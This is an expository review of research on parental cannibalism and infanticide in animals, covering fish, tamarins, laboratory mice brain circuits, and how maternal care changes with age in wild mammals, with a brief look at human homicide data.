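If males ate eggs mainly for food, hungry males should eat more of them. Vallon, Anthes and Heubel (2016), in *Water mold infection but not paternity induces selective filial cannibalism*, note that tests have often found no clear effect of hunger. They examined two alternative explanations in the common goby, a small marine fish. A male might eat infected eggs to stop mould from spreading, or he might eat eggs that another male had fertilised.

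In the first experiment, each male received a clutch in which half the eggs had been exposed to mould, after every visibly infected egg had been scraped off. Within a day, the males ate 56 per cent of the exposed eggs and 34 per cent of the others. Males with their own eggs ate 41 per cent and males with a stranger's eggs ate 51 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The exposed eggs were also older, but the pattern was similar in a second experiment that used eggs of the same age and kept half of each clutch in saltier water, where mould barely grew.

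A male who eats infected eggs may be protecting the rest of his brood, but he also gets a meal, so this doesn't rule out the energy hypothesis. *You eat what you are*, a study of a fish with paternal care, links filial cannibalism to personality differences between males. Bose (2022), in *Parent-offspring cannibalism throughout the animal kingdom*, reviewed more than four decades of research and found no single main explanation, because the causes differ between groups of animals.

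Aquarium studies can show how many parents do not eat their young. In *Hypoxia increases the risk of egg predation in a nest-guarding fish*, 3 of 31 males ate the whole clutch, 12 ate part of it, and 16 ate none.

### Desertion and loss of young in wild mammals

Counts like these are rare for wild mammals. In the best-known argument about desertion in carnivores, the biologist D. E. N. Tait proposed in 1980 that a grizzly bear may leave more offspring by abandoning a single cub and breeding again than by spending years rearing it.

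A mother bear can sometimes raise more surviving young by abandoning a healthy single cub, as an invented example shows. Suppose a mother who rears her litters breeds every three years and has two cubs at a time, each with a 0.6 probability of surviving. She then produces an average of 1.2 survivors every three years, or 0.4 a year. If rearing her present litter delays the next one by two years, she loses 0.8 expected survivors. Two cubs would yield 1.2, so she should keep them, but a single cub would yield only 0.6, so she would do better to leave it even if it were healthy. The example does not show how often bears desert their cubs.

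Giant pandas often bear twins, but a wild mother usually rears only one. Zookeepers can save both by swapping them between the mother and an incubator, so the cub she neglects is not always too weak to live. By contrast, Vanderheyden and colleagues cite an observation of a free-ranging dog that killed and ate two of her pups when they were already ill and dying.

Marsupials bear tiny young that do most of their growing in the pouch. During a drought, a red kangaroo's milk may fail and the young in her pouch may die. She often carries a dormant embryo that resumes developing once suckling stops, so she can replace the lost infant quickly if conditions improve. An early loss therefore sets back her reproduction relatively little, but if her milk dries up because she is starving, she has not necessarily withdrawn care in any other sense.

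Some kangaroos and their smaller relatives drop their pouch young when a predator chases the mother or people trap her. Losing the infant may help her escape. But it may simply be a by-product of fear, if she loses control of the muscles that close the pouch. Showing that she benefits would not be enough to decide between these explanations.

### Marmosets and tamarins

Among the species in which mothers have been seen killing their own infants in the wild, marmosets and tamarins are the closest parallel to humans. They usually bear twins, which together weigh 16 to 20 per cent as much as the mother. Carrying the twins is so tiring that the carriers lose weight. Fathers, older offspring and other group members share the work, and usually only one female in the group breeds.

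When a second female in a group breeds, the two mothers compete for helpers. *Reproductive failure, possible maternal infanticide, and cannibalism in wild moustached tamarins* (Culot, Lledo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2011) lists ten infanticides in wild marmosets and tamarins. Females other than the mother committed seven, and five of those seven killers were pregnant. Mothers committed two, and the last killer was unidentified. No killer was known to be male, and a male would gain little, because nursing hardly delays a mother's next pregnancy in these species. Nautilus reports that a dominant tamarin may kill her own daughter's infants.

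One of the two mothers belonged to a group of moustached tamarins in the Peruvian Amazon. Between 2005 and early 2007, when the group had four or five adult and nearly adult males, she bore three sets of twins and lost only one infant in its first months. Her daughter then began to breed too, and the number of males fell to three and later two. The next four births in the group all failed. After the first of these, an infant fell repeatedly from heights of up to 25 metres, and males retrieved it several times before leaving it on the ground.

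In February 2008 the mother bore twins again, a month before her daughter was due to give birth. The next morning, observers saw her biting and eating the head of her newborn son. They never saw the other twin again. Nobody saw her start, so the infant may already have been dead, although the observers had heard none of the calls that usually follow a fall or a predator's attack. Genetic tests confirmed that she was the mother, and a post-mortem found no disease.

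Culot and colleagues interpret the case as parental manipulation, an evolved strategy rather than a breakdown. They support this with records of 40 infants from three groups. When one female was breeding, 80 per cent of the 30 infants survived to three months, compared with 20 per cent of the 10 infants when two were breeding. Survival was 75 per cent in groups with at least three male helpers and 42 per cent in groups with one or two.

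These figures show that infants born in such circumstances had poor prospects, but they do not show that the lack of helpers caused all the deaths. In 2007 and 2008 the group had two breeding females and few males at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The analysis also treats twins as independent cases. More generally, successful mothers may have more helpers because their earlier offspring survived and stayed. In zoo records of golden lion tamarins, infants in groups with more adults also tended to survive better, but most deaths came so soon after birth that more help might not have prevented them.

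The case has other possible explanations. The mother did not have the swollen nipples that are normal after a birth. If she had little milk, her infants were in danger no matter how many males could carry them. Culot and colleagues reject pathology because they would expect it mainly in places that people have disturbed, and this group had been used to observers for years. But that does not rule out illness or stress in one mother. They also suggest that she could gain by leaving the helpers to her daughter's infants. A grandchild counts only half as much as a child towards her inclusive fitness, so the helpers would have to do more than twice as much good for her daughter's infants as for her own. The daughter's twins also died or disappeared within days.

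The other mother, a saddleback tamarin at the same field station, was in a similar situation. Another female in her group was also breeding, and the two gave birth two and a half months apart. An earlier study of the same species had found that both litters did well only when the births were at least three months apart.

*A Case of Maternal Infanticide in the Black Tufted-Ear Marmoset* (González-Carvajal and Miranda, 2024) reports a later case that fits less well. The researchers watched a mother in a Brazilian city park nurse one of her twins, move away from the group and bite its face while it cried. She ate part of its head. The group had no other adult female, and one of its two adult males was carrying the other twin, which survived for at least two more months. Two males may have been too few to help with two infants, but no other female had given birth. The researchers suggest that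 the mother needed nutrients or was limiting her investment, but leave the cause open.

In records of 659 infants born in captive colonies of cotton-top tamarins, parents commonly rejected infants in the first week, but less so if they had grown up in families or had raised infants before. Some parents may therefore reject infants because they have not learned to care for them, rather than in response to poor prospects.

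### Hrdy's cooperative-breeding argument

Hrdy argues that marmoset, tamarin and human mothers all depend on allomothers, others who help care for an infant. In Natural History's *Mothers and Others*, she reasons that a mother whose young need so much care that she can't rear them alone should commit herself according to how much help she can expect. Signs of support, such as the presence of kin or a willing partner, would then increase her care, and their absence would reduce it. That would explain why abandonment is less rare in these species than in other primates.

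The argument is plausible, and it leads to predictions that researchers can test in women, for instance by studying support and depression after birth. But the comparison across species rests on very few cases. Marmosets and tamarins inherited their way of rearing young from a common ancestor, so they and humans count as only about two independent examples. Humans and these monkeys also share other traits that might explain the pattern. Both bear infants that take a lot of time and energy to rear, and can have another before the last is independent.

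Selection can favour abandoning young even when mothers do not depend on helpers. Tait's argument applies to bears that rear their cubs alone. Hrdy claims more specifically that help is an especially important cue for mothers in cooperatively breeding species. A direct test would compare mothers of the same species who have equally healthy infants and enough food but different amounts of help.

Researchers also disagree about whether humans are cooperative breeders. Under the usual strict definition, the helpers must be sexually mature animals that do not breed, and fewer than 5 per cent of mammals qualify. In communal breeding, several breeding females share the care of their young. In *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* (2024), Chaudhary, Page and colleagues tested how well each label fits two foraging peoples, the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of Congo. They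 used wearable sensors to record who was near 49 children under four.

Only 6 per cent of the time that Agta children spent near possible helpers was with adults of reproductive age who were not having children. Among the BaYaka, the figure was 4 per cent. Siblings and unrelated people in the camp accounted for the largest shares, and many of the helpers were themselves children or adolescents. About 31 per cent of the time was with people who were having their own children. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that neither label fits. The sensors recorded only who was nearby, not who fed or comforted the child, so the data probably understate what fathers and grandmothers contribute through food.

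This objection weakens the analogy with tamarins. A tamarin mother may lose her few male helpers to one rival, whereas a mother in an Agta camp can draw on many people, including other mothers who exchange childcare with her. Losing any one helper should therefore matter less to the Agta mother, unless that person provides something nobody else can. The objection does not refute Hrdy's main idea, which requires only that human mothers have long relied on help.

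### Chance sightings and missing rates

Most reports of mothers killing their young in the wild come from people studying something else. Vanderheyden and colleagues observed 38 female dogs for 1,129 hours and recorded one infanticide, by a female who was not the mother. Three other litters disappeared within days of birth while nobody was watching. When a litter disappears unseen, observers cannot tell whether the mother killed it, another female did, or the young died of disease.

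A half-eaten body is also weak evidence that an adult killed the pup. *All the Pups We Cannot See* describes video recordings of 109 litters of laboratory mice and 950 births. Adults clearly killed pups on only seven occasions and probably did so on another 13, and many of the pups they ate were already dead. Claims that rodent mothers cull their litters therefore need evidence that the pups were alive when the mother attacked. In the wild, observers may also be unsure which female is the mother, especially when several have given birth. They rarely have genetic tests like those from the Peruvian tamarins.

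The most serious gap in the evidence is the missing count of mothers who faced the same conditions and did not kill. If most mothers in groups with few helpers keep caring for their young, a report of a killing in such a group is weak evidence that the lack of help caused it. The records of moustached tamarins allow a rough check. Of the 40 infants, 10 were born when two females were breeding, including the one possibly killed by its mother. If one of the 40 had been killed at random, the chance that it was among those 10 would have been one in four.

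## Laboratory experiments: litter culling and the brain circuits for care and attack

In litter culling, a mother kills some of her newborn litter and rears the others. Laboratory researchers can change the number of young she has or the amount of food she gets, then count the pups she loses. Field observers seldom know what a mother would have done with fewer young or more food. Much of the laboratory work uses hamsters and mice, which bear large litters and sometimes eat part of them.

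### Changing the litter or the food

In the classic 1977 test, the psychologists Day and Galef removed pups from some newborn golden hamster litters and added pups to others. Mothers with extra pups ate more of them, and mothers with reduced litters ate fewer. Because the experimenters set the litter sizes, the difference cannot be explained simply by hamsters who bear many pups being more inclined to eat them. Day and Galef concluded that eating pups is a normal part of a hamster's maternal behaviour and adjusts the litter to the number she can rear.

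More deaths in larger litters don't by themselves show that a mother is adjusting litter size. If every pup has a one-in-four chance of being eaten, a litter of 12 loses three pups on average and a litter of eight loses two, even though the mother isn't adjusting anything. A mother who aims to keep eight would eat four of the 12 and none of the eight. Testing for adjustment therefore means comparing the proportion of pups eaten in litters of different sizes and checking whether those litters end up closer in size.

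Other researchers changed the mothers' food supply. Schneider and Wade found that underfed hamster mothers killed more of their pups than well-fed mothers did, which connects the killing to the mother's condition as well as to the size of her litter. Perrigo made mice run in a wheel for their food. When they had to run further, house mice tended to kill some of their pups and rear the rest, whereas deer mice generally did not kill theirs. Hunger and hard work therefore do not always make a nursing rodent kill her pups. The contrast fits the idea that the two species evolved different responses to scarcity, but they differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

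These results make litter culling look more like an evolved strategy than a breakdown caused by captivity, because all the animals were captive, yet the killing varied with the litter or the food. However, some of the missing pups may have died before their mothers ate them, and counting dead pups does not show whether culling helps a mother rear more young over her lifetime.

### Opposing circuits in the brain

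The medial preoptic area (MPOA) is part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and much instinctive behaviour. Female rats with damage to the MPOA stop building nests, licking pups and carrying them to the nest, although they can still move and perceive much as before. Jamieson and Kohl report that researchers have confirmed its importance for parental care in mice, sheep and marmosets. The MPOA also contributes to mating, sleep and the control of body temperature.

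Other brain cells promote attacks on infants. Some are in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), a region next to the MPOA. In 2023 Mei and colleagues studied these cells in Rockland-Swiss mice, a strain whose virgin females are unusually likely to kill pups. They found that the females needed certain BNST cells to kill pups, and that activating those cells could make them do it (summarised in Miyamichi, 2024, *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*).

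The BNST cells and a group of MPOA cells inhibit each other directly, so whichever group is more active tends to silence the other. Mei and colleagues tested this with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen nerve cells on or off. Activating the connection from the MPOA to the BNST prevented killing, and when they suppressed it, females killed pups.

In mothers, the MPOA cells become easier to excite and the BNST cells harder, which shifts the balance towards care, but the circuit for attack remains. According to the review *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis*, activating the BNST cells with light triggered infanticide in females that did not otherwise kill pups and suppressed maternal behaviour in nursing females. The mothers behaved normally again once the light was turned off.

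Neglect and attack have partly separate causes in the brain. Jamieson and Kohl describe cells in another part of the hypothalamus, the perifornical area. Stimulating one branch of these cells makes a mouse investigate pups less, stimulating another makes it avoid them, and stimulating a third promotes attack. An attack on a pup involves more than a very weak urge to care, even though evolutionary theory can treat neglect and killing as different degrees of withdrawing investment.

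### Hunger and attacks by virgin mice

Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, showed how hunger can influence whether a female cares for pups or attacks them. They used virgin females from a common inbred strain that had never met pups. Such females usually either ignore pups or care for them. The researchers put two pups, one to three days old, in each female's cage and filmed for 15 minutes. They repeated the test after the females had gone without food for several hours, usually six.

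About 60 per cent of the hungry females attacked the pups. The proportion levelled off after three hours without food and fell once the females had eaten for an hour or two. Hunger increased attacks both among females that had cared for the pups in the first test and among those that had ignored them.

Hungry females were no more likely than before to attack adult mice or crickets, so hunger had not made them aggressive in general. They did not behave more anxiously in standard tests, and other sources of stress did not produce the same change in their behavior toward pups. They also did not seem to mistake the pups for food. AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that drive hunger, normally become less active as soon as a hungry mouse detects food, but they became more active when hungry females investigated pups.

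The AgRP neurons nevertheless caused the attacks. Activating them made fed females attack, and silencing them in hungry females greatly reduced attacks. These neurons branch to many parts of the brain, so Cao and colleagues stimulated some branches separately. All five fed females attacked after 30 minutes of stimulation of the branches to the MPOA. Stimulating the branches to another part of the hypothalamus made mice eat more without changing how they treated pups. Hunger therefore seems to affect eating and attack through partly separate connections.

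In the MPOA, the hunger neurons release a signalling molecule called neuropeptide Y. It reduces the current through channels that keep MPOA cells ready to fire, so the cells fire less. When the researchers reduced neuropeptide Y in the hunger neurons' branches in the MPOA, hungry females took longer to attack but ate as much as before. The attacks did not stop altogether, perhaps because some neuropeptide Y remained. A drug that blocked the channels made fed females attack.

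In recordings from the MPOA during attacks, baseline activity fell with each successive attack, and the size of the fall predicted how soon the next attack would come. The change therefore seems to reinforce itself once an attack has begun, although these recordings came from only five females.

### The ovarian cycle

The females that did not attack were apparently just as hungry as those that did, since both groups ate similar amounts afterwards and had similar blood levels of a hunger hormone. The groups differed in their stage of the ovarian cycle, which lasts four or five days in mice. Attacks were least common in oestrus, the fertile stage, and most common in metestrus, the stage that follows it. The attack rate rose with the ratio of two hormones, progesterone to oestradiol.

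Cao and colleagues then removed the receptors for one hormone or the other from MPOA cells. They compared the results with the rates they expected from the cycle stages of the females in each group.

| Virgin females after food deprivation | Attacked | Expected with receptors intact |
|---|---|---|
| In metestrus | 70% | |
| In oestrus | 32% | |
| No oestradiol receptor in the MPOA | 100% | 40% |
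| No progesterone receptor in the MPOA | 23% | 53% |

Removing the receptors from the region that contains the hunger neurons made no difference. Females without the receptors in the MPOA did not attack before they were hungry, so the hormones alter the response to hunger but do not cause attacks by themselves. The proposed explanation is that MPOA cells have more of the channels that neuropeptide Y acts on during oestrus, so it blocks only some of them and the cells can keep firing.

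The experiments that changed one part of the circuit at a time are strong evidence about causes, but the percentages are less certain because the groups were small. They correspond to about six of 19 females in oestrus and three of 13 without the progesterone receptor, and only four females received the channel-blocking drug. The hormone ratio was also a poor predictor of which individuals would attack, accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in the statistical model.

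Cao and colleagues tested nine mice in mid-pregnancy and 12 near the end. The mice attacked at about the rates predicted from the hormone ratios of virgins. Jamieson and Kohl report that by late pregnancy, female mice normally care for pups as fully as mothers do. A strong tendency to care therefore does not by itself prevent hunger from triggering an attack.

### Mothers choosing between pups and food

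Nursing mothers behaved very differently in an experiment by Alcantara, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Hypothalamic Circuit that Modulates Feeding and Parenting Behaviors*. The researchers placed 13 mothers and 10 virgins, one at a time, in a three-chamber arena. One end chamber had a food dispenser. The other had nesting material, a shelter with one pup inside, and five more pups scattered around it. The virgins had already spent time with pups on two or three days, which encouraged them to provide care.

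When the females had already eaten, both mothers and virgins carried the pups to the shelter before feeding. After 16 to 18 hours without food, most virgins ate first, while most mothers still carried the pups first. Hungry mothers also ate less when pups were present, whereas hungry virgins ate about the same amount either way.

Hunger still affected the mothers' care. They brought in every pup but took longer because they broke off to eat. They also spent less time in the chamber with the pups, although their nests were about as good as usual. Their priorities are more striking given that nursing mice ate nearly four times as much a day as they had before pregnancy, and their hunger neurons were more active than those of virgins even when both had eaten.

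Alcantara and colleagues also tested the MPOA's part in this choice by silencing the MPOA cells that had been active when seven mothers cared for their young. With these cells silenced, hungry mothers collected fewer pups and ate more in the first ten minutes, but by the end of the 40-minute session they had eaten about as much as they did with the cells working. Silencing the cells had changed what the mothers did first rather than how hungry they were.

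### How firmly motherhood protects care

Hungry virgins do not always attack pups. Alcantara and colleagues reported no attacks by their virgins, despite the longer fast, so the difference between the two studies is not simply one between virgins and mothers. Experience with pups is a likely reason, since Jamieson and Kohl note that hunger does not make virgin females attack if they have had repeated contact with pups. Such contact can lead females to care for pups even after their ovaries have been removed, so some of the protection does not depend on pregnancy or birth.

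The virgins had learned to care for pups, but most of them went to the food first. This suggests that motherhood, or the much longer contact with pups that comes with it, has an effect beyond that of a few sessions with pups. The mothers had been through pregnancy and birth and had also lived with their own pups, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of hormones from those of experience.

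Stress experiments show a similar pattern. In virgin female rats, a stress hormone injected into the brain suppressed care and at higher doses led to infanticide, but earlier experience with pups prevented the killing. Mother rodents are highly resistant to stress around the time of birth. When threatened, mother mice tend to carry an exposed pup to safety instead of fleeing.

Several mechanisms seem to support this resilience. The hormone oxytocin helps to start maternal care, yet Miyamichi reports that mice without it, or without its receptor, are fairly normal mothers except when food is scarce and stress is high. A warm laboratory cage with plenty of food can therefore hide the loss of a mechanism that a mother would need in harsher conditions.

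The choice between pups and food was also a mild test, because a mother who collected her pups first only delayed her meal by some minutes. The experiment could not show whether she would keep nursing all her pups through days of too little food, which is closer to the conditions under which underfed hamsters and house mice made to work hard killed some of theirs. A mother may collect her pups before eating and still reduce her litter if the shortage lasts.

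### Fathers

Male laboratory mice change even more than females. Virgin males often kill pups, even when they have eaten. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (Bales, Finnerty-Haggerty and colleagues, 2026) describes how males attack less while they live with a pregnant female and stop once the pups are born. Scent contributes to the attacks, since virgin males kill fewer pups if they have lost the organ that detects certain chemical signals.

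Fathers, like mothers, can still attack pups. Bales and colleagues report that fathers became more infanticidal when researchers activated a pathway into the MPOA from a region near the amygdala. Activating cells within the MPOA can also stop attacks. Alcantara and colleagues tested ten virgin males, five of which attacked pups. When the researchers activated one type of MPOA cell in the same ten males, none attacked and five carried pups to the nest.

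Care by fathers may have fewer backup mechanisms than care by mothers. According to Miyamichi, removing oxytocin from one of the brain regions that produce it markedly reduced care by male mice but had little effect on care by mothers. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025) identified a group of cells that is active only in nursing mothers and strengthens their care. These cells act on a second group that contributes to parenting in both sexes. Androgens, hormones such as testosterone, alter the second group in ways that promote attacks on pups.

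Most male laboratory mice would do little to rear young in nature, so species with more active fathers are a useful comparison. Bales and colleagues report that male African striped mice that produce more agouti-signalling protein tend to give less care. This protein is chemically related to the one that AgRP neurons are named after, so a link with hunger is worth testing, but the association does not show that hunger reduces care in these fathers.

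### Mechanism and evolved function

Cao and colleagues suggest that the effect of hunger may help females respond adaptively to pups when food is scarce. Some of their results look like an evolved response. The attacks were specific to pups, depended on the female's reproductive state and became less common once she had eaten. If hunger had caused a general breakdown in behavior, the attacks would probably have been less selective.

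It is harder to exclude the possibility that the attacks are a by-product. The MPOA normally inhibits the cells that drive attacks. If selection favoured a less active MPOA during hunger because it freed females to look for food, attacks could be an accidental result of losing that inhibition. The circuit would look the same whether the attacks were an adaptation or a by-product, so the test is whether females that attack pups when hungry leave more descendants than females that merely ignore them.

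The virgins also had no young of their own, so a virgin that attacks a stranger's pup is not withdrawing parental investment. Any benefit to her would have to come from something else, such as removing a future competitor. Her behaviour is closer to the killing of neighbours' young in wild mammals than to litter culling. The experiment also did not establish that she would have killed the pup, because the researchers normally removed the pups at the first attack. Ethical and legal limits prevented them from testing whether the females would eat the pups.

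The strain also matters. Kohl (2020), in *Parenting*, points out that laboratory mice have been artificially selected and are less aggressive towards pups than other mice. Mice of an inbred strain are also nearly identical genetically, so testing many of them reveals little about how the response varies in a natural population. The 60 per cent rate is specific to these virgins under these conditions, and the rate in wild mice could be much higher or lower.

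In the Francis Crick Institute's *Hunger influences the behaviour of female mice towards pups* (2025), Kohl, who led the study, says that mice and humans have similar enough brain structure and hormones that they may combine signals such as hunger and hormonal state in similar ways. But Cao adds that humans do not have the same simple behavioural switches. A few missed meals would therefore probably not turn a woman against a baby, even if hunger and hormones affect some of the same brain regions in both species.

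## Records of mothers by age: whether care rises as future births run out

The terminal investment hypothesis predicts that mothers give more to their current young as they age. This change would be much slower than the effect of hunger, which can alter within hours how a female treats infants. If the hypothesis is right, abandonment should be most common among young mothers, who have the most births ahead of them.

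The main evidence comes from long-term studies of wild mammals, in which researchers mark females of known age and record what happens to their young. The idea that mothers give more care as their future births run out was already well established when *Reproductive effort and terminal investment in iteroparous animals* (Clutton-Brock, 1984) reviewed it, using deer as the example. Results since then have been mixed, partly because age changes much else about a mother besides the number of births she has left.

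### Comparing old mothers with young ones

The main rival account is senescence, the decline of the body in old age. An old mother may try harder than a young one and still produce less milk. If researchers measure only how many of her young survive, they will conclude that she invested less.

Mothers may do better as they age simply because they have learned how to rear young, rather than because they have fewer births left. *Patterns of age-related change in reproductive effort* (Paterson, Rotella and colleagues, 2016) reports on Weddell seals in Antarctica. At 35 days, the pup of a first-time mother weighed an estimated 7.9 kg less than the pup of an experienced mother who had also bred the year before.

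Old mothers are also survivors. Suppose a population has 50 strong ewes and 50 weak ones, and every weak ewe dies before age 12. The table gives invented survival rates for their lambs.

| | Mother aged 5 | Mother aged 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ewes | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Weak ewes | 0.4 | None alive |
| Average of living ewes | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Following the same ewes through their lives shows that none improved with age, and that every ewe that reached 12 did worse than she had at 5. A researcher who only compares the ewes alive at each age will miss this decline and find that lambs do better with older mothers.

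Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021) analysed the yearly births of 673 female rhesus macaques, from maturity to death, on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. Births don't measure care, however, because a female who gives birth less often in old age may be failing physically or may be spending longer on each infant.

Following the same mothers as they age also does not separate effort from ability. Fisher and Blomberg (2011), in *Costs of Reproduction and Terminal Investment by Females in a Semelparous Marsupial*, argue that a proper test must show both that older mothers put more effort into their young and that this extra effort reduces their own survival or later breeding. Otherwise, older mothers may just be better at raising young. Researchers have rarely found clear evidence of both.

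### Seals and moose

Weddell seals are a good species for measuring maternal effort because a mother nurses a single pup for five or six weeks and eats little during that time, so most of the milk comes from her reserves. On average she loses 40 per cent of her weight, while the pup more than triples its own.

Paterson and colleagues weighed 856 pups three times each over 11 years, and 214 mothers soon after they gave birth. Mothers weighed an estimated 395 kg at age 7, 480 kg at 20 and 442 kg at 28. The weight of newborn pups also rose and then fell with the mother's age, from 29 kg for mothers aged 7 to 32 kg for those aged 18 and 28 kg for those aged 31.

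After birth, however, pups gained weight faster the older their mothers were, steeply up to a maternal age of about 12 and very slightly after that. The late rise is so small that it could be due to chance, but the argument for extra effort does not depend on it. The oldest mothers had smaller reserves, and their pups still grew at least as fast as those of mothers in their prime, so the oldest mothers seem to have given up a larger share of their reserves.

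Paterson and colleagues call this terminal allocation rather than terminal investment, because they could not test whether giving the extra milk left the old mothers worse off. They also used the pups' growth to infer how much the mothers gave them, and did not weigh the mothers again at weaning.

Moose showed the reverse pattern. Ericsson (2001), in *Age-related reproductive effort and senescence in free-ranging moose, Alces alces*, followed radio-collared females of known age in Sweden. Older mothers bore heavier calves, whether they had one or more, which suggests greater effort during pregnancy. But more of their calves died over the summer, and an old mother's calf had to be heavier at birth than a younger mother's to have the same chance of surviving. Litters also became smaller from about age 12.

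Old seals appear to give less before birth and more afterwards, while old moose appear to do the reverse. Researchers have cited both patterns in support of terminal investment. The hypothesis is very hard to refute if an increase at either stage counts in its favour, whatever happens at the other. To test it fairly, researchers would have to specify in advance when the increase should come, or add up the effort over the whole period of care.

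### Bighorn sheep, reindeer and red deer

The longest records, of bighorn sheep in Alberta, Canada, mostly count against the hypothesis. Festa-Bianchet and King (2007), in *Age-related reproductive effort in bighorn sheep ewes*, followed one population from 1982 to 2006. A ewe bears at most one lamb a year, and about 88 per cent of ewes produced one each year from the age of 4 until 13, when the proportion began to fall. The lambs of old ewes survived about as well as those of ewes in their prime. Ewes that had bred successfully before the age of 9 tended to live longer, so the old ewes were mostly high-quality mothers. Even they showed no clear increase in effort.

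Martin and Festa-Bianchet (2011), in *Age-independent and age-dependent decreases in reproduction of females*, tracked reproductive effort by how close a ewe was to death rather than by her age. They had nearly complete breeding records for 90 ewes that died between the ages of 7 and 18. Reproductive effort fell over a ewe's last two breeding attempts, however old she was when she died. Terminal investment predicts a rise at this point, at least in ewes with some physical sign that death is near. Ewes killed suddenly, for example by a cougar, would have no such sign, but that would explain effort staying level rather than falling, so failing health is a more likely reason for the fall.

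A mother's age can affect her young for life. Marchand, Renaud and Festa-Bianchet (2025), in *A family history*, used 50 years of records from Ram Mountain, also in Alberta. Offspring born when their mother was 5 or 6 lived about two years longer than siblings born when she was 12 or 13, and the daughters among them weaned about 1.5 more lambs over their lives. The lifespan analysis covered 290 offspring of 124 mothers and excluded lambs that died in their first year.

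To deal with the problem of survivors, Marchand and colleagues included both a mother's age at each birth and her lifespan in their calculation. Long-lived mothers had longer-lived offspring, as one would expect if they were stronger throughout life. Leaving out the mother's lifespan made the decline with her age look slightly smaller, so selective survival hid only a little of the decline.

The researchers suggest that older ewes protect themselves by giving less care, so that more of the strain of breeding falls on their young. That would be close to the opposite of terminal investment. But the researchers did not measure care, and poor milk from an ageing body would have the same effect. The father's age made no clear difference to the offspring's lifespan. Rams give no care, so this fits the idea that the mother's care or condition is responsible, but the fathers of only 120 of the offspring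 were known. Showing that holding back is a strategy would require evidence that old ewes who give less care live longer or bear more lambs than those who give more.

In *Age-related reproductive effort*, Weladji, Mysterud and Holand weighed 1,956 calves of semi-domestic reindeer. Mothers older than 7 had lighter calves, even after allowing for the mothers' own weight. They concluded that the hypothesis that care rises as future births run out is wrong, or that reproduction takes a greater toll on older females, or both. The theory could still hold if the toll rises with age, because its prediction assumes that care takes about the same fraction of a mother's remaining future at any age.

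Research on red deer supports the trade-off behind the theory but not its prediction that care improves in old age. Nussey, Kruuk and colleagues, in *The rate of senescence in maternal performance increases with early-life fecundity*, found that females who had borne more young early in life declined faster as mothers later on. Breeding seems to use up something a mother will need later, but these deer became worse mothers as they aged.

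### When the young of old mothers die

Senescence can also look like neglect. *Senescence and costs of reproduction* describes a small, short-lived rodent in which more young died around birth once mothers were older than about 600 days, although these mothers had smaller litters. The surviving young grew normally. Losing a few pups reduces how much milk a mother must produce, so the result resembles that of litter culling. But the deaths could equally occur because old mothers bear more pups that are too weak to live.

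Among wild geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, infants were less likely to survive the older their mothers were. According to *Female reproductive ageing persists despite high infanticide risk*, infant deaths linked to the mother's death became more common as mothers aged, while the risk of infanticide did not change with the mother's age. An infant that dies because its mother has died may have had excellent care until then. Among the chacma baboons in the same study, middle-aged mothers had the best results.

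The gelada deaths also point to a gap in the usual prediction, because a mother who may not live long enough to wean her infant gains less by starting to rear it. Old age therefore reduces both the benefit of care and the number of future births a mother gives up to provide it, and care should rise only if the second falls faster. This matters most in species whose young depend on their mothers for years.

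### Making the future look short

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by changing an animal's apparent chance of survival instead of waiting for it to age. They usually inject dead microbes or insert a harmless piece of nylon. The immune system responds as if to an infection, but there is no live germ to weaken the animal. If the animal treats this response as a cue that death may be near, it should give more care to its present young.

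Bonneaud and colleagues vaccinated breeding female house sparrows. The vaccinated birds were more likely than others to lay a replacement clutch, and their nestlings were larger and heavier. Duffield and colleagues reviewed experiments on terminal investment and found that most reported a significant result in its favour.

That support largely disappears when the effect sizes are pooled. Across 96 papers on 54 species, excluding humans, domestic animals and laboratory strains, an immune challenge lowered reproductive investment by about 5 per cent on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The measures of investment included courtship and egg-laying as well as care of the young.

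Old animals increased their investment by an average of 18 per cent, though this increase could be due to chance. They differed clearly from young animals in the main analysis, but not in a second analysis that used another measure of effect size. Only 33 of the 506 estimates came from old animals, apparently mostly insects, so they provide very little evidence about mammals. Paterson and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Velando, Drummond and Torres in which birds whose reproductive effort had declined with age raised it again when their immune system was under attack.

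Duffield and colleagues proposed that an animal's response to a threat changes once the threat passes a threshold. Under a mild threat, an animal does best to save its strength and breed later. Once the threat is severe enough that it will probably not breed again, it should put its remaining strength into breeding now. An old animal has fewer chances to breed ahead of it, so a milder threat should be enough to make it switch. This would explain why the same injection makes some animals put more into breeding and others less. But unless researchers can predict where the threshold lies, almost any result will fit the proposal. A competing model assumes that breeding itself damages the body, and predicts that most threatened animals would do better to put less into breeding.

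Among mammals studied in the field, Weddell seals provide the best case for terminal investment and bighorn sheep the best case against it. The hypothesis has failed as a general rule that mothers care more as they age, but a narrower version, in which some females give a larger share of their remaining resources, is still plausible.

### Canadian homicide records

The theory predicts that a human mother is most likely to kill a newborn when she is young, has little support or has a sick baby. In *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson tested this with Canadian records and reported that the mothers who killed infants were disproportionately young. These mothers were also disproportionately unmarried, which is evidence about the effect of a partner's help rather than of age.

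Harris, Hilton and colleagues, in *Children killed by genetic parents versus stepparents*, later examined 378 killings of children under 12 in a Canadian police database. Genetic mothers committed 111 of them. These mothers were 27 on average, and their victims just over two. An average age cannot test the prediction, because it depends on how old mothers in the population are. A test needs the number of killings per mother at each age, counting only mothers with children young enough to be at risk.

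Even a higher rate of infanticide among young mothers has other possible explanations. Young unmarried mothers are more often poor and isolated. Some hide the pregnancy, give birth alone and kill the baby in panic or for fear of discovery. These circumstances would produce the same pattern even if a woman's future births had no influence. Harris and colleagues object that poverty and family breakdown do not explain why some parents kill when most in the same position do not. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to youth, since nearly all young unmarried mothers keep their babies alive.

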